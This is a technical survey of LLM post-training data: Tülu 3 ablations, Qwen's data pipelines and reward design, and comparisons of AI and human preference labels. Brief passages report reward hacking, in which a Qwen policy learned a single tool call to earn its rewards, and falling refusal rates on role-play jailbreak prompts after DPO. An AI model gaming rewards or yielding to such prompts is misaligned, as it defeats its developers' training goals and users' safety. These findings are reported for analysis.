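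| AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MATH, 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval, 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval, 8B | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety, 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Elsewhere in the same paper the 8B averages are 60.6, 64.7 and 65.1, because two of the tests have different scores there. The gain from each stage hardly changes.

About two-fifths of DPO's gain at 8B came from AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by a language model that may share GPT-4o's preferences. The gains of 10.5 points on MATH and 8.1 on GSM8K are easier to trust because no language model scores those tests.

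Although the average score rose, the safety score fell by almost six points with DPO and by another 1.7 with RLVR. The decline was steepest on prompts that try to get around the model's restrictions by asking it to play a character without any. The 8B model refused 88% of these after SFT and 62% at the end of training. Its score rose from 90.4 to 93.3 on a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, so it hadn't simply become worse at telling the two apart.

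At 8B, RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval, which all test skills covered by its training data. Most other scores hardly moved. These gains may be slightly too high because the team evaluated the 8B model every 100 training steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, which favours lucky results on those two tests. At 70B, the average score rose by only 0.1 points.

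The SFT data made a larger difference than either later stage. Llama 3-generation models trained on Tülu 2's SFT mixture averaged 48.3 at 8B and 63.6 at 70B. The new mixture raised the 8B average by about 12 points, nearly three times as much as DPO did. The IFEval score rose from 42.3 to 72.8. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of tests, because Ai2 selected the new data to do well on these twelve tests and the older mixture predates that choice.

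### Removing one source at a time

To find out which parts of the SFT mixture mattered, Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model again without WildChat, without the safety data, without the persona data, and without the mathematics data:

| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
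| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 93.5 |

The four averages are within a point of each other, but they reflect very different effects. Each average covers twelve tests, so a change on one test moves it by only a twelfth as much. Removing the persona data lowered IFEval by 19.2 points, which alone would lower the average by 1.6. The average actually fell by 1.5, so the model did about as well as before on the other eleven tests overall, although it had lost 30% of its training examples.

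The safety and mathematics data had similarly narrow effects. Three-quarters of the drop without safety data came from the safety score, and nine-tenths of the drop without mathematics data came from GSM8K and MATH. Removing WildChat, by contrast, lowered ten of the twelve scores, mostly by a point or two, with the largest drop on AlpacaEval 2. Its effect was probably broad because real users' requests cover many subjects.

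Without the persona data, GSM8K rose slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8, and MATH fell by only 1.4 points. Lambert and colleagues write that this data improved every skill it was built for, but the GSM8K scores don't support that for grade-school mathematics. Two-thirds of the mathematics examples were generated using personas, yet the remaining 114,000, from two public collections, seem to have been nearly enough for these two tests. The experiment without any mathematics data shows that such data was essential, but not that Ai2 needed this much.

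Removing one source at a time measures only what that source adds when all the others are present, so two datasets that teach the same skill can both look unimportant. It also makes the training set smaller, which could itself lower the scores, since Ai2 found that the average kept rising as it trained on larger portions of the full mixture. Replacing the removed examples with others would have shown whether their content mattered or only their number. The persona result suggests that number alone mattered little, at least at this scale.

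### How far random seeds move the scores

Two SFT runs on the same data give slightly different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model with five seeds and got average scores from 59.8 to 60.1. With three seeds at 70B, they got 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

The best run at each size became the final SFT model. This is best-of-$K$ selection on a small scale, and it makes the full mixture look slightly better than it is. Measured from the mean of the five 8B runs, which is 59.9, the drop without WildChat is about 1.0 instead of 1.2. That is still more than three times the whole spread between seeds. All four ablations at 8B therefore show real differences in the average, assuming that the reduced mixtures vary about as much from seed to seed as the full one. The differences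 between the ablations are less certain. The averages without safety data and without mathematics data are only 0.2 apart, which is too close to rank them.

Scores on single tests vary more between runs than the twelve-test average does, because random variation partly cancels out in an average. Across the five runs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.13 points. If the twelve tests vary independently, a typical single test has a standard deviation about $\sqrt{12}$ times as large, or nearly half a point. By that estimate, the 19.2-point drop on IFEval is far beyond chance, and so is the 12.1-point drop on GSM8K without mathematics data. The 0.6 points that GSM8K gained without persona data could easily be noise. The estimate is rough because Lambert and colleagues published no seed scores for single tests.

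At 70B, the three SFT seeds differ by up to 2.6 points, more than any of the four ablations changed the average at 8B. Ai2 reported these ablations only at 8B. If it had run each one once at 70B, chance could have hidden or reversed the effect on the average, though a drop like the one on IFEval would probably still have been visible. DPO added 3.3 points at 70B, only a little more than the spread between seeds, but it started from the best of the three SFT runs, so a lucky choice of seed doesn't explain the gain. The 0.1 points from RLVR are too small to be meaningful.

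### Tests that Ai2 had kept aside

Seeds only show whether a difference would appear again on the same test. To check whether it would carry over to other tests, Ai2 set aside a second group of tests and didn't look at their scores while developing the models. One of these tests, IFEval-OOD, works like IFEval but uses 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Another, DeepMind Mathematics, covers 56 kinds of mathematical problem.

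| Training data, 8B SFT model | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without WildChat | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve the score on IFEval-OOD. GPT-4o's prompts covered the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval, and the model learned those rather than how to follow precise instructions in general. The mathematics data did help on unfamiliar problems. Without it, the score on them fell by nine points, about as much as on MATH.

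The gains from the later stages also partly carried over. On five of these tests, the 8B model averaged 29.9 after SFT, 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B model averaged 41.0 after SFT and 44.4 after both DPO and RLVR. DPO raised the 8B model's IFEval-OOD score from 17.6 to 23.9, so the preference pairs may have taught it something more general about constraints than the SFT examples did. The 70B model's preference mixture had no persona pairs, and its score barely changed.

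Ai2's recipe did better than Meta's on one group of tests and worse on the other. On the twelve tests that Ai2 used during development, Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 at 8B and Meta's assistant 62.9, with most of the lead coming from safety and AlpacaEval 2. On seven tests that Ai2 had set aside, Tülu 3 averaged 34.2 and Meta's assistant 36.4. The same thing happened at 70B, where Tülu 3 led by 76.2 to 74.1 on the first group and trailed by 47.2 to 51.3 on the second. Ai2 had chosen its data with the first group in mind, which would favour Tülu there. Meta may have done the same with some of the second group, but nobody outside the company can check because they don't have its training data.

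## How does Qwen select its training data?

Alibaba, like Meta, releases its models without their post-training data, so its technical reports are the main evidence of how it chose that data. In 2023, human annotators scored responses. By 2025, Alibaba was also using programs, reference answers and other Qwen models to select responses, and it described using human preferences mainly for open-ended requests.

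### Human scores and PPO in the first Qwen

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a recipe much like Llama 2's but without rejection sampling. Alibaba annotated conversations in several styles for SFT and left out data built from fixed prompt templates, which it thought might limit the model. To collect preferences, it sorted prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for variety and complexity. Qwen models of different sizes answered the prompts, and annotators scored the answers to determine the preference pairs.

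The reward model learned in two rounds, first from a vast collection of comparisons and then from the annotators' judgements of Qwen's own responses. Alibaba tested it after each round, which shows what the second set of labels added:

| Share of test pairs ranked correctly | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen responses from before RLHF | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen responses, some from RLHF models | 61.6% | 69.7% |
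| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, base set | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, online set | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI's summary pairs | 69.6% | 70.0% |

The new labels raised accuracy by 12 and 8 points on Qwen's responses but hardly at all elsewhere. This supports Meta's practice of buying new comparisons for each version of Llama 2-Chat. However, Qwen's test pairs probably also came from annotators following the same guidelines, so the reward model may have learned the guidelines as much as the characteristics of Qwen's responses. Its accuracy was five points lower on the set that included responses from RLHF models. Those responses may have been less like its training data, or closer in quality and therefore harder to rank.

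Alibaba then ran PPO and mixed in pre-training text so that the model wouldn't lose other skills. The KL penalty alone was enough to protect performance on tests outside code and mathematics. Later releases relied heavily on automatic checks in those two subjects.

Three annotators then ranked several models' answers to 300 Chinese instructions. The 14B model did significantly better after PPO than after SFT alone, though it still trailed GPT-4. The reports on Llama, Tülu and Qwen rarely include a human evaluation of the same model before and after a single stage. This one measures the combined effect of the reward model, its labels and PPO. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of nearly six points.

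### Qwen2's automated methods

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to minimise human annotation. A tagging model labelled a large collection of instructions, and the team corrected the tags by hand and selected a varied, representative set. Qwen models made some instructions harder by adding constraints. Qwen models of several sizes then answered the instructions, and annotators ranked the answers. Each ranking provided a good answer for SFT and pairs of answers for preference training. Choosing the SFT answer this way is rejection sampling with a person in place of the reward model.

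Annotators struggle to judge or write some responses reliably at scale, particularly when a task needs expertise or patience. Yang and colleagues used four automated methods to produce data for such tasks. For mathematics, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that reached the right answer and that the model also rated as reasonable. The model's rating may filter out solutions that were right by luck, although a model can miss faults in its own reasoning. The team also paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem to create preference data.

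For code, the model wrote both a solution and test cases, and the team ran the solution against the tests. As with Llama 3's synthetic code, this check misses any error that the solution and the tests share. The team used the same method for instructions with checkable constraints, having the model write a Python function to test the responses.

For creative writing, the team collected high-quality literary works in the public domain and had models write instructions that each work could answer. The responses in these SFT examples are therefore by published authors, whose writing few annotators could match. The instructions are the weak point, since a model can only infer what request would have led to each text. For role-play, the team gave models character profiles from sources such as Wikipedia and had them write both the instructions and the responses.

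The remaining method, known as constitutional AI, used written principles on matters such as safety. The team told models to write some responses that followed a principle and others that broke it. If the principle forbids falsehoods, one response to the sky prompt might explain scattering and the other might claim that the sky reflects the ocean. The instructions determine which response is labeled better, so no judge has to compare them. The label is wrong if the model doesn't follow its instructions, for example by writing a harmless response when told to write a harmful one.

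The SFT set had more than 500,000 examples. Preference training began with offline DPO on pairs prepared in advance. In the online stage, the current policy generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. This let the policy learn from its latest mistakes, as in PPO, while keeping the simple training step of DPO.

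Yang and colleagues report no comparison of scores with and without any of these methods. At 72 billion parameters, the assistant's MATH score rose by 26.5 points from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2, but the base model's score rose by 17.0 points, so much of the improvement may have come from pre-training. Comparing these gains doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because Alibaba mixed instruction data into Qwen2's pre-training. The 7B Qwen2 assistant fell well behind Meta's Llama 3 8B at following instructions, and the team planned to improve its post-training data.

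### A mathematical reward model trained on checked answers

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of specialised maths models whose data later went into the general Qwen2.5 models. Alibaba gathered about 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems and had its best model so far write several step-by-step solutions to each. For problems with a stored answer, Alibaba chose among the solutions that reached it. Some synthetic problems had no reliable answer, so Alibaba used a weighted majority vote among the solutions to find the most plausible one. A reward model helped choose the best few solutions, and Alibaba then repeated the process with the improved model. The final set had 2 million English solutions, between three and four per problem, and 500,000 Chinese ones.

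Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Ignoring the weights, suppose the model gets the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 25% of the time. With enough samples, the vote is almost certain to be right. If the percentages are swapped, it is almost certain to be wrong, and drawing more samples makes an error more likely. Voting is therefore most likely to put wrong solutions into the training set on the problems that are hardest for the model.

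Alibaba labeled the reward model's training data by checking answers rather than collecting human preferences. It sampled six responses to each of 618,000 problems and marked each response positive if its final answer was correct and negative otherwise. A problem with $k$ correct responses gives $k(6-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, from five pairs when $k$ is 1 or 5 to nine when $k$ is 3. Alibaba dropped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, since they give no pairs. It added responses from other versions and sizes of the model so that the remaining problems wouldn't all be easy.

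Alibaba wanted this reward model to judge the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, but the labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the same positive label as a proper solution. The reward model could still learn to give such a solution a low score if the same trick usually produced wrong answers to other problems.

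For reinforcement learning, Alibaba sampled eight responses to each problem and kept only the problems with two to five correct ones, about 66,000 in total. A problem that the model solves half the time has an 82% chance of passing this filter. The chance is about 4% for one it solves nine times in ten, and 6% for one it solves one time in twenty. The reward then combined the reward model's score $r_m$ with the verifier's verdict $r_v$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

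$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

A correct response always has a reward between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. If the reward model scores a correct response −2 and a wrong one +2, their final rewards are 0.27 and −0.27, so the correct response still gets the higher reward. The reward model can only change the order among the correct responses and among the wrong ones, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the reward model's errors.

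That limit is weaker when every response in a group is correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the 32 responses to a problem by subtracting their mean reward and dividing by their standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward alone, 32 correct responses would all get the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them. The reward model still gives them different scores, and the division scales up even tiny differences. As the policy improves and more groups are entirely correct, more of its training depends on the reward model's scores.

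The 72B model scored 4.4 points higher in English and 6.1 points higher in Chinese than the previous mathematical model. Alibaba also changed the base model, the pre-training data and the SFT data, so the gains can't be credited to the reward model.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks in Qwen2.5

For the general Qwen2.5 models, Alibaba doubled the SFT set to over a million examples, including the step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-Math. Training responses had often been shorter than 2,000 tokens, so Alibaba added longer ones. It took long texts from the pre-training data, had a model write prompts for them, much as it had done with literary works, and used Qwen2 to filter out poor matches. The resulting models could write up to 8,192 tokens.

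A critic model and a scoring system made up of several models checked the responses, and Alibaba kept only those that every system rated flawless. For Llama 3, Meta instead kept an example if either filter rated it highly. Alibaba's rule keeps less data but lets through fewer bad responses. If two filters each independently miss one bad response in ten, one in a hundred gets past both. More get through when the filters are related models that miss the same errors.

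The strict rule may also remove too many hard prompts, as Meta's filter for code did. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* does not report what share of responses passed or compare the rule with a looser one.

Alibaba then split preference training according to whether it could check the answer. It used an offline stage for mathematics, code, logical reasoning and precise instructions, because reward models have trouble evaluating them. The SFT model answered new prompts, and the checks from the SFT stage sorted its responses into chosen and rejected for DPO. About 150,000 pairs remained after further human and automated review. Both responses in each pair came from the SFT model, so this data was much more on-policy than Tülu 3's pairs.

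In an online stage, a reward model scored responses for qualities that no program can measure. Its labelling criteria covered truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. With the sky prompt, the offline stage could teach the policy to write three paragraphs, and the online stage could teach it to make them suitable for a ten-year-old.

Alibaba trained the reward model on both human and automated preference labels. It also added the DPO pairs, so the reward model learned from the results of the automatic checks. The responses were sampled at various temperatures from models taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. That variety should make the reward model more reliable when the policy's style changes during training.

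During GRPO, Qwen was trained first on the prompts whose eight responses had the most varied scores. A wide spread gives the policy more to learn from if it reflects real differences in quality. It may also mean that the reward model is erratic on that prompt, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Qwen2.5's 72B assistant scored 83.1 on MATH, 14 points more than Qwen2's, but its base model had already gained 11 points over Qwen2's base model. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, the assistant's score rose much more, from 48.1 to 81.2. The two assistants differed in their base models, SFT data and both preference stages, so this gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

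### The four stages of Qwen3

Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, which Alibaba calls thinking mode. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four post-training stages for the largest models: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT that combines the two modes, and reinforcement learning on general tasks.

The first stage, the cold start, used problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with verified answers or test cases. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to filter out prompts whose answers were hard to verify and problems that the model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. The first filter would exclude the sky prompt. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, then generated several solutions to each remaining problem. If it consistently failed on a problem, human annotators assessed its responses. If it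 succeeded at least once, Alibaba discarded solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, signs of guessing, or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It also discarded solutions that mixed languages inappropriately or looked too similar to its validation problems.

Alibaba kept this stage short because it wanted the model to learn the form of long reasoning but still be able to find better ways of solving problems than QwQ's during reinforcement learning. Meta gave a similar reason for using only light SFT on Llama 4.

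The second stage used 3,995 problems, each with a verifier, compared with 66,000 for Qwen2.5-Math. The problems had to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still learnable, and spread over many subjects. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. A small set of problems can therefore be enough for a large gain, but without a comparison run on an unselected set, we can't tell whether the careful selection was necessary.

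In the third stage, Alibaba taught the model to answer directly as well. For thinking mode, it used rejection sampling on solutions that the second-stage model wrote to the cold-start problems. Llama 3's largest model hadn't improved from training on its own output, but Alibaba only wanted this data to preserve its model's reasoning skills. For direct answers, it used curated data on many subjects and assessed the responses with automatically generated checklists.

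The final stage covered more than 20 tasks and used several kinds of reward. Rules checked requirements such as format. Where a reference answer existed, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the response with it, which can accept a correct answer that a rigid script would reject for its wording. For other requests, a reward model trained on human preference data scored the response. For tasks that needed tools, the model being trained also received feedback from running the tools.

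Alibaba tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After combining the modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| False-premise questions (in-house) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Tool use (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
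| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The last two stages improved instruction-following and tool use considerably but made mathematics and programming slightly worse. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The declines are small (2.4 points on AIME'24 is less than one problem), so they might not reappear in a second training run. The gains on IFEval and tool use are much larger, but general RL rewarded those same skills. That stage used all its rewards together, so the table can't show how much the human preference data contributed.

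### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba didn't put its smaller Qwen3 models through all four post-training stages. It first trained them on responses that larger Qwen3 models wrote in both thinking and non-thinking modes. Each small model then wrote its own responses, and Alibaba trained it to bring its probabilities for every next token closer to those of a larger model. Meta later used a similar method for Muse Glimmer.

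To test this second step, Alibaba started from an 8B model that had completed the first. It continued training with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematical and programming prompts:

| Training of the 8B model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
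| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the computing, probably partly because it gives feedback on every token instead of once per solution. Both runs began from the same model, which makes this the closest thing to a controlled comparison in Alibaba's accounts of Qwen's post-training.

Distillation takes less training time only if a stronger model already exists. The 1,800 hours cover the distillation run but not the reinforcement learning that the larger model had already gone through. Alibaba's largest models had no stronger Qwen3 model to learn from.

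Alibaba also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so the gain is one problem per test, which is too small to establish the claim.

Alibaba kept the combination of rules and model judges when it extended Qwen3 to images and video. In early experiments with tools, the policy learned to make a single tool call regardless of the task, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for accuracy and reasoning. Alibaba added a reward for making about as many calls as a Qwen model had estimated the task would need.

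Qwen3 is no longer the newest generation. *APTER* (2026) cites a Qwen3.5 model and *RAP* (2026) fine-tunes a Qwen3.8 model. The recipes for these newer models may differ from the ones described here.

### How many labels came from people?

The reports on Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count some of the SFT examples, preference pairs and prompts used in post-training, but don't separate human labels from automated ones. Yang and colleagues aimed for "minimal human annotation" in Qwen2 but give no figure for how close they came. The Qwen2.5 report doesn't give the share of its reward model's preference pairs that people labelled.

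Qwen's benchmark scores therefore can't show that AI feedback can replace human labels, or how much human labelling a developer would need to match those scores. Knowing the ratio of human to AI labels wouldn't be enough either, because a small number of human labels can have a large effect. A reward model may learn from a human-labelled pair only once, but it then scores every response in online training. To measure the effect of the human labels, a developer would have to train two models from the same base, with the same prompts and responses, using the human labels for one and a model's labels for the other.

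## Are AI preference labels as good as human ones?

The cleanest test would have people and a language model separately label the same pairs of responses to the same prompts. Researchers would then train two copies of one model with the same settings, one on each set of labels, and people who had labelled nothing would compare the results. If anything else differed between the two runs, such as the age of the responses or the number of pairs, it could explain a difference in quality.

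### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came closest to this test. They took public human preferences on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and giving harmless ones. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, labelled the same pairs again. For each set of labels they trained a reward model, then used it to train a small PaLM 2 model with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Human raters compared the results:

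| Human evaluation | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% |

The models trained on AI labels and human labels did not differ by a statistically significant amount on summaries or helpfulness. When raters compared the two directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. That model's lead on harmlessness was significant, and both models beat the SFT model, whose responses were harmless 64% of the time.

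The labels still differed in one way besides their source. PaLM 2 gave each response in a pair a probability, such as 0.6 and 0.4, while the human label recorded only the winner. A reward model trained on the AI labels could therefore also learn which pairs were close.

The harmlessness result may also partly reflect how raters measured harmlessness. The original annotators had picked the safer of two responses, even if both were safe or both were harmful, whereas the final raters judged each response separately. With its best prompt, PaLM 2 agreed with the original annotators on only 72% of these pairs, yet its labels produced the safer model, so a judge's disagreements with human labels are not always mistakes.

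Lee and colleagues also read the two models' summaries side by side. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, and the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind rating of 70 examples, the summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Agreement, noise and cost

PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels 78% of the time on summaries and 69% on helpfulness. Lee and colleagues compare the first figure with an earlier estimate that annotators of the same summaries agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The comparison probably overstates PaLM 2's reliability, because they measured the 78% only on pairs where the annotator had been confident. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on only 58.6% of Llama 2's helpfulness pairs, many of which were close in quality.

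Even a perfect judge couldn't match individual annotators every time. Suppose each annotator picks the more popular response with probability $m$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If two annotators agree 75% of the time, $m$ is about 0.85, so a judge that always picked the more popular response would match an individual annotator on 85% of the pairs. This figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard, and it is an upper limit because a mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same average agreement would give a lower one.

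Nor does every wrong label do the same harm. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer response A, and suppose a labeller reverses a person's choice at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The share $q$ of labels that favour A then satisfies

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $q$ is 0.65. The labels still favor A, though less strongly, so a reward model can learn the right order from enough pairs. For close pairs, it needs about four times as many as it would without random errors. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, more pairs only reinforce the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

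An experiment with a smaller judge fits this account. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy, matched human preferences on only 62.7% of the summary pairs. The model trained on them still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge's labels, a gap that was not quite significant (p = 0.07). But in another test, a policy trained on labels that matched human preferences more often did significantly better than one trained on worse labels. Agreement with people therefore matters, but a large drop in agreement doesn't necessarily cause an equally large drop in the policy's quality.

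Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones at 2023 prices. Interconnects' estimate for Llama 2's human labels came to a little under $6 per comparison. At that price, human labels for the 8B Tülu 3 model's 271,409 preference pairs would cost about $1.5 million, and AI labels at a tenth of the price would cost about $150,000. The true figures could be quite different, because Llama 2's annotators also wrote the prompts and held conversations of several turns.

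Speed allows a kind of feedback that people can't provide. In one variant, Lee and colleagues left out the reward model and had PaLM 2 Extra-Small rate every new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the average rating weighted by the judge's own probabilities,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from the policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model's training data goes out of date as the policy changes, while the judge can assess each new response directly.

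### Sending the hard pairs to people

An AI judge labels many pairs correctly, so a developer could pay people to label only the pairs it probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to find them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, then a reward model trains on those labels and scores both responses in each pair. If the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's labels and is probably right. A small or negative gap means that the label conflicts with that pattern, or that the reward model could not learn anything from the pair. For example, if GPT-4o usually preferred answers with the requested three paragraphs but once chose one with five, that pair would probably have a negative gap.

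People relabel a selection of these doubtful pairs. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs whose labels look reliable. Many of the remaining doubtful pairs are left out. After a few rounds, the latest reward model labels the entire dataset, and DPO trains the policy on those labels.

Xu and colleagues compared four sources of labels on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model:

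| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs chosen at random for people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of pairs targeted for people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People alone | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels did nearly as well as human ones, much as PaLM 2's had. On dialogue they were 6.5 points behind, and training on them brought no improvement over SFT. The dialogue data came from the same Anthropic collection that Lee and colleagues had used, yet the two closest tests had different results on dialogue. They also used different judges, final evaluators and training methods. Xu and colleagues deliberately did little to tune GPT-4o's prompt, and they ran DPO directly on its labels, without a reward model to average out random errors.

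Random human labels helped little because most of them matched GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on about 75% of the dialogue pairs, so relabelling a random 6% would correct only 1.5% of the dataset. Targeted relabelling finds more mistakes for the same money. Its benefit also depended on how the reward model used the corrections. In a separate test on dialogue, the reward model's agreement with human labels rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds of the full method. It reached only 75.8% without repeating the process or excluding doubtful pairs, and 75.7% without any new human labels.

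It is less clear why the targeted mixture beat fully human labels. Xu and colleagues credit the cleaning, since human labels contain mistakes and biases too. If they are right, human labels cleaned the same way might have done at least as well. Their human labels also seem unusually consistent. The final reward models matched these labels on 91.8% of dialogue test pairs and 89.6% of summary pairs, but if annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time, a model could match their labels at most about 87% of the time. On data with noisier labels, paying people to correct the judge might help less.

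Simply combining the two kinds of label gave Lee and colleagues no improvement over human labels alone. People can also help an LLM judge before it labels anything. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, the judges follow the human annotators' guidelines and see up to eight labelled examples, retrieved for each pair from a trusted set. Later judges in the project could also search the web, which should help with factual claims they can't assess from memory. But when Lee and colleagues added eight examples to a detailed prompt for judging summaries, PaLM 2's agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%.

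### Fourteen datasets from different sources

Most of the other evidence compares entire datasets. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, often called Tülu 2.5, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, starting each time from the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model. They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories and found that synthetic datasets generally did better than those labelled by people or collected from websites. UltraFeedback had the highest average score.

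The datasets also differed in prompts, responses and size. Size is the easiest of these to account for, because Ivison and colleagues reduced some of the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs and also tested smaller parts of UltraFeedback:

| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| Nectar, reduced | AI | 60,908 | 58.4 |
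| HH-RLHF (Anthropic), reduced | People | 60,908 | 57.8 |
| Five parts of UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | about 10,000 each | 57.3 to 58.6 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |

The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a comparison in which only the labeller changes, since they belong to one project. The GPT-4 version scored 0.7 points higher but had twice as many pairs. Among the datasets of 60,908 pairs, UltraFeedback scored 3.2 points higher than the human-labelled HH-RLHF. It also scored 2.6 points higher than Nectar, another synthetic dataset, so replacing people with a model can't explain most of its advantage. With about 10,000 pairs, UltraFeedback was no better than the human-labelled HelpSteer.

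Labellers for both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback scored several aspects of each response, and the response with the higher average counted as better. When Ivison and colleagues instead used GPT-4's single overall scores for UltraFeedback, the trained model's average benchmark score fell from 61.0 to 60.3. That drop is as large as the gap between the two AlpacaFarm sets, so how a developer asks for a judgement may matter about as much as whether a person or a model gives it.

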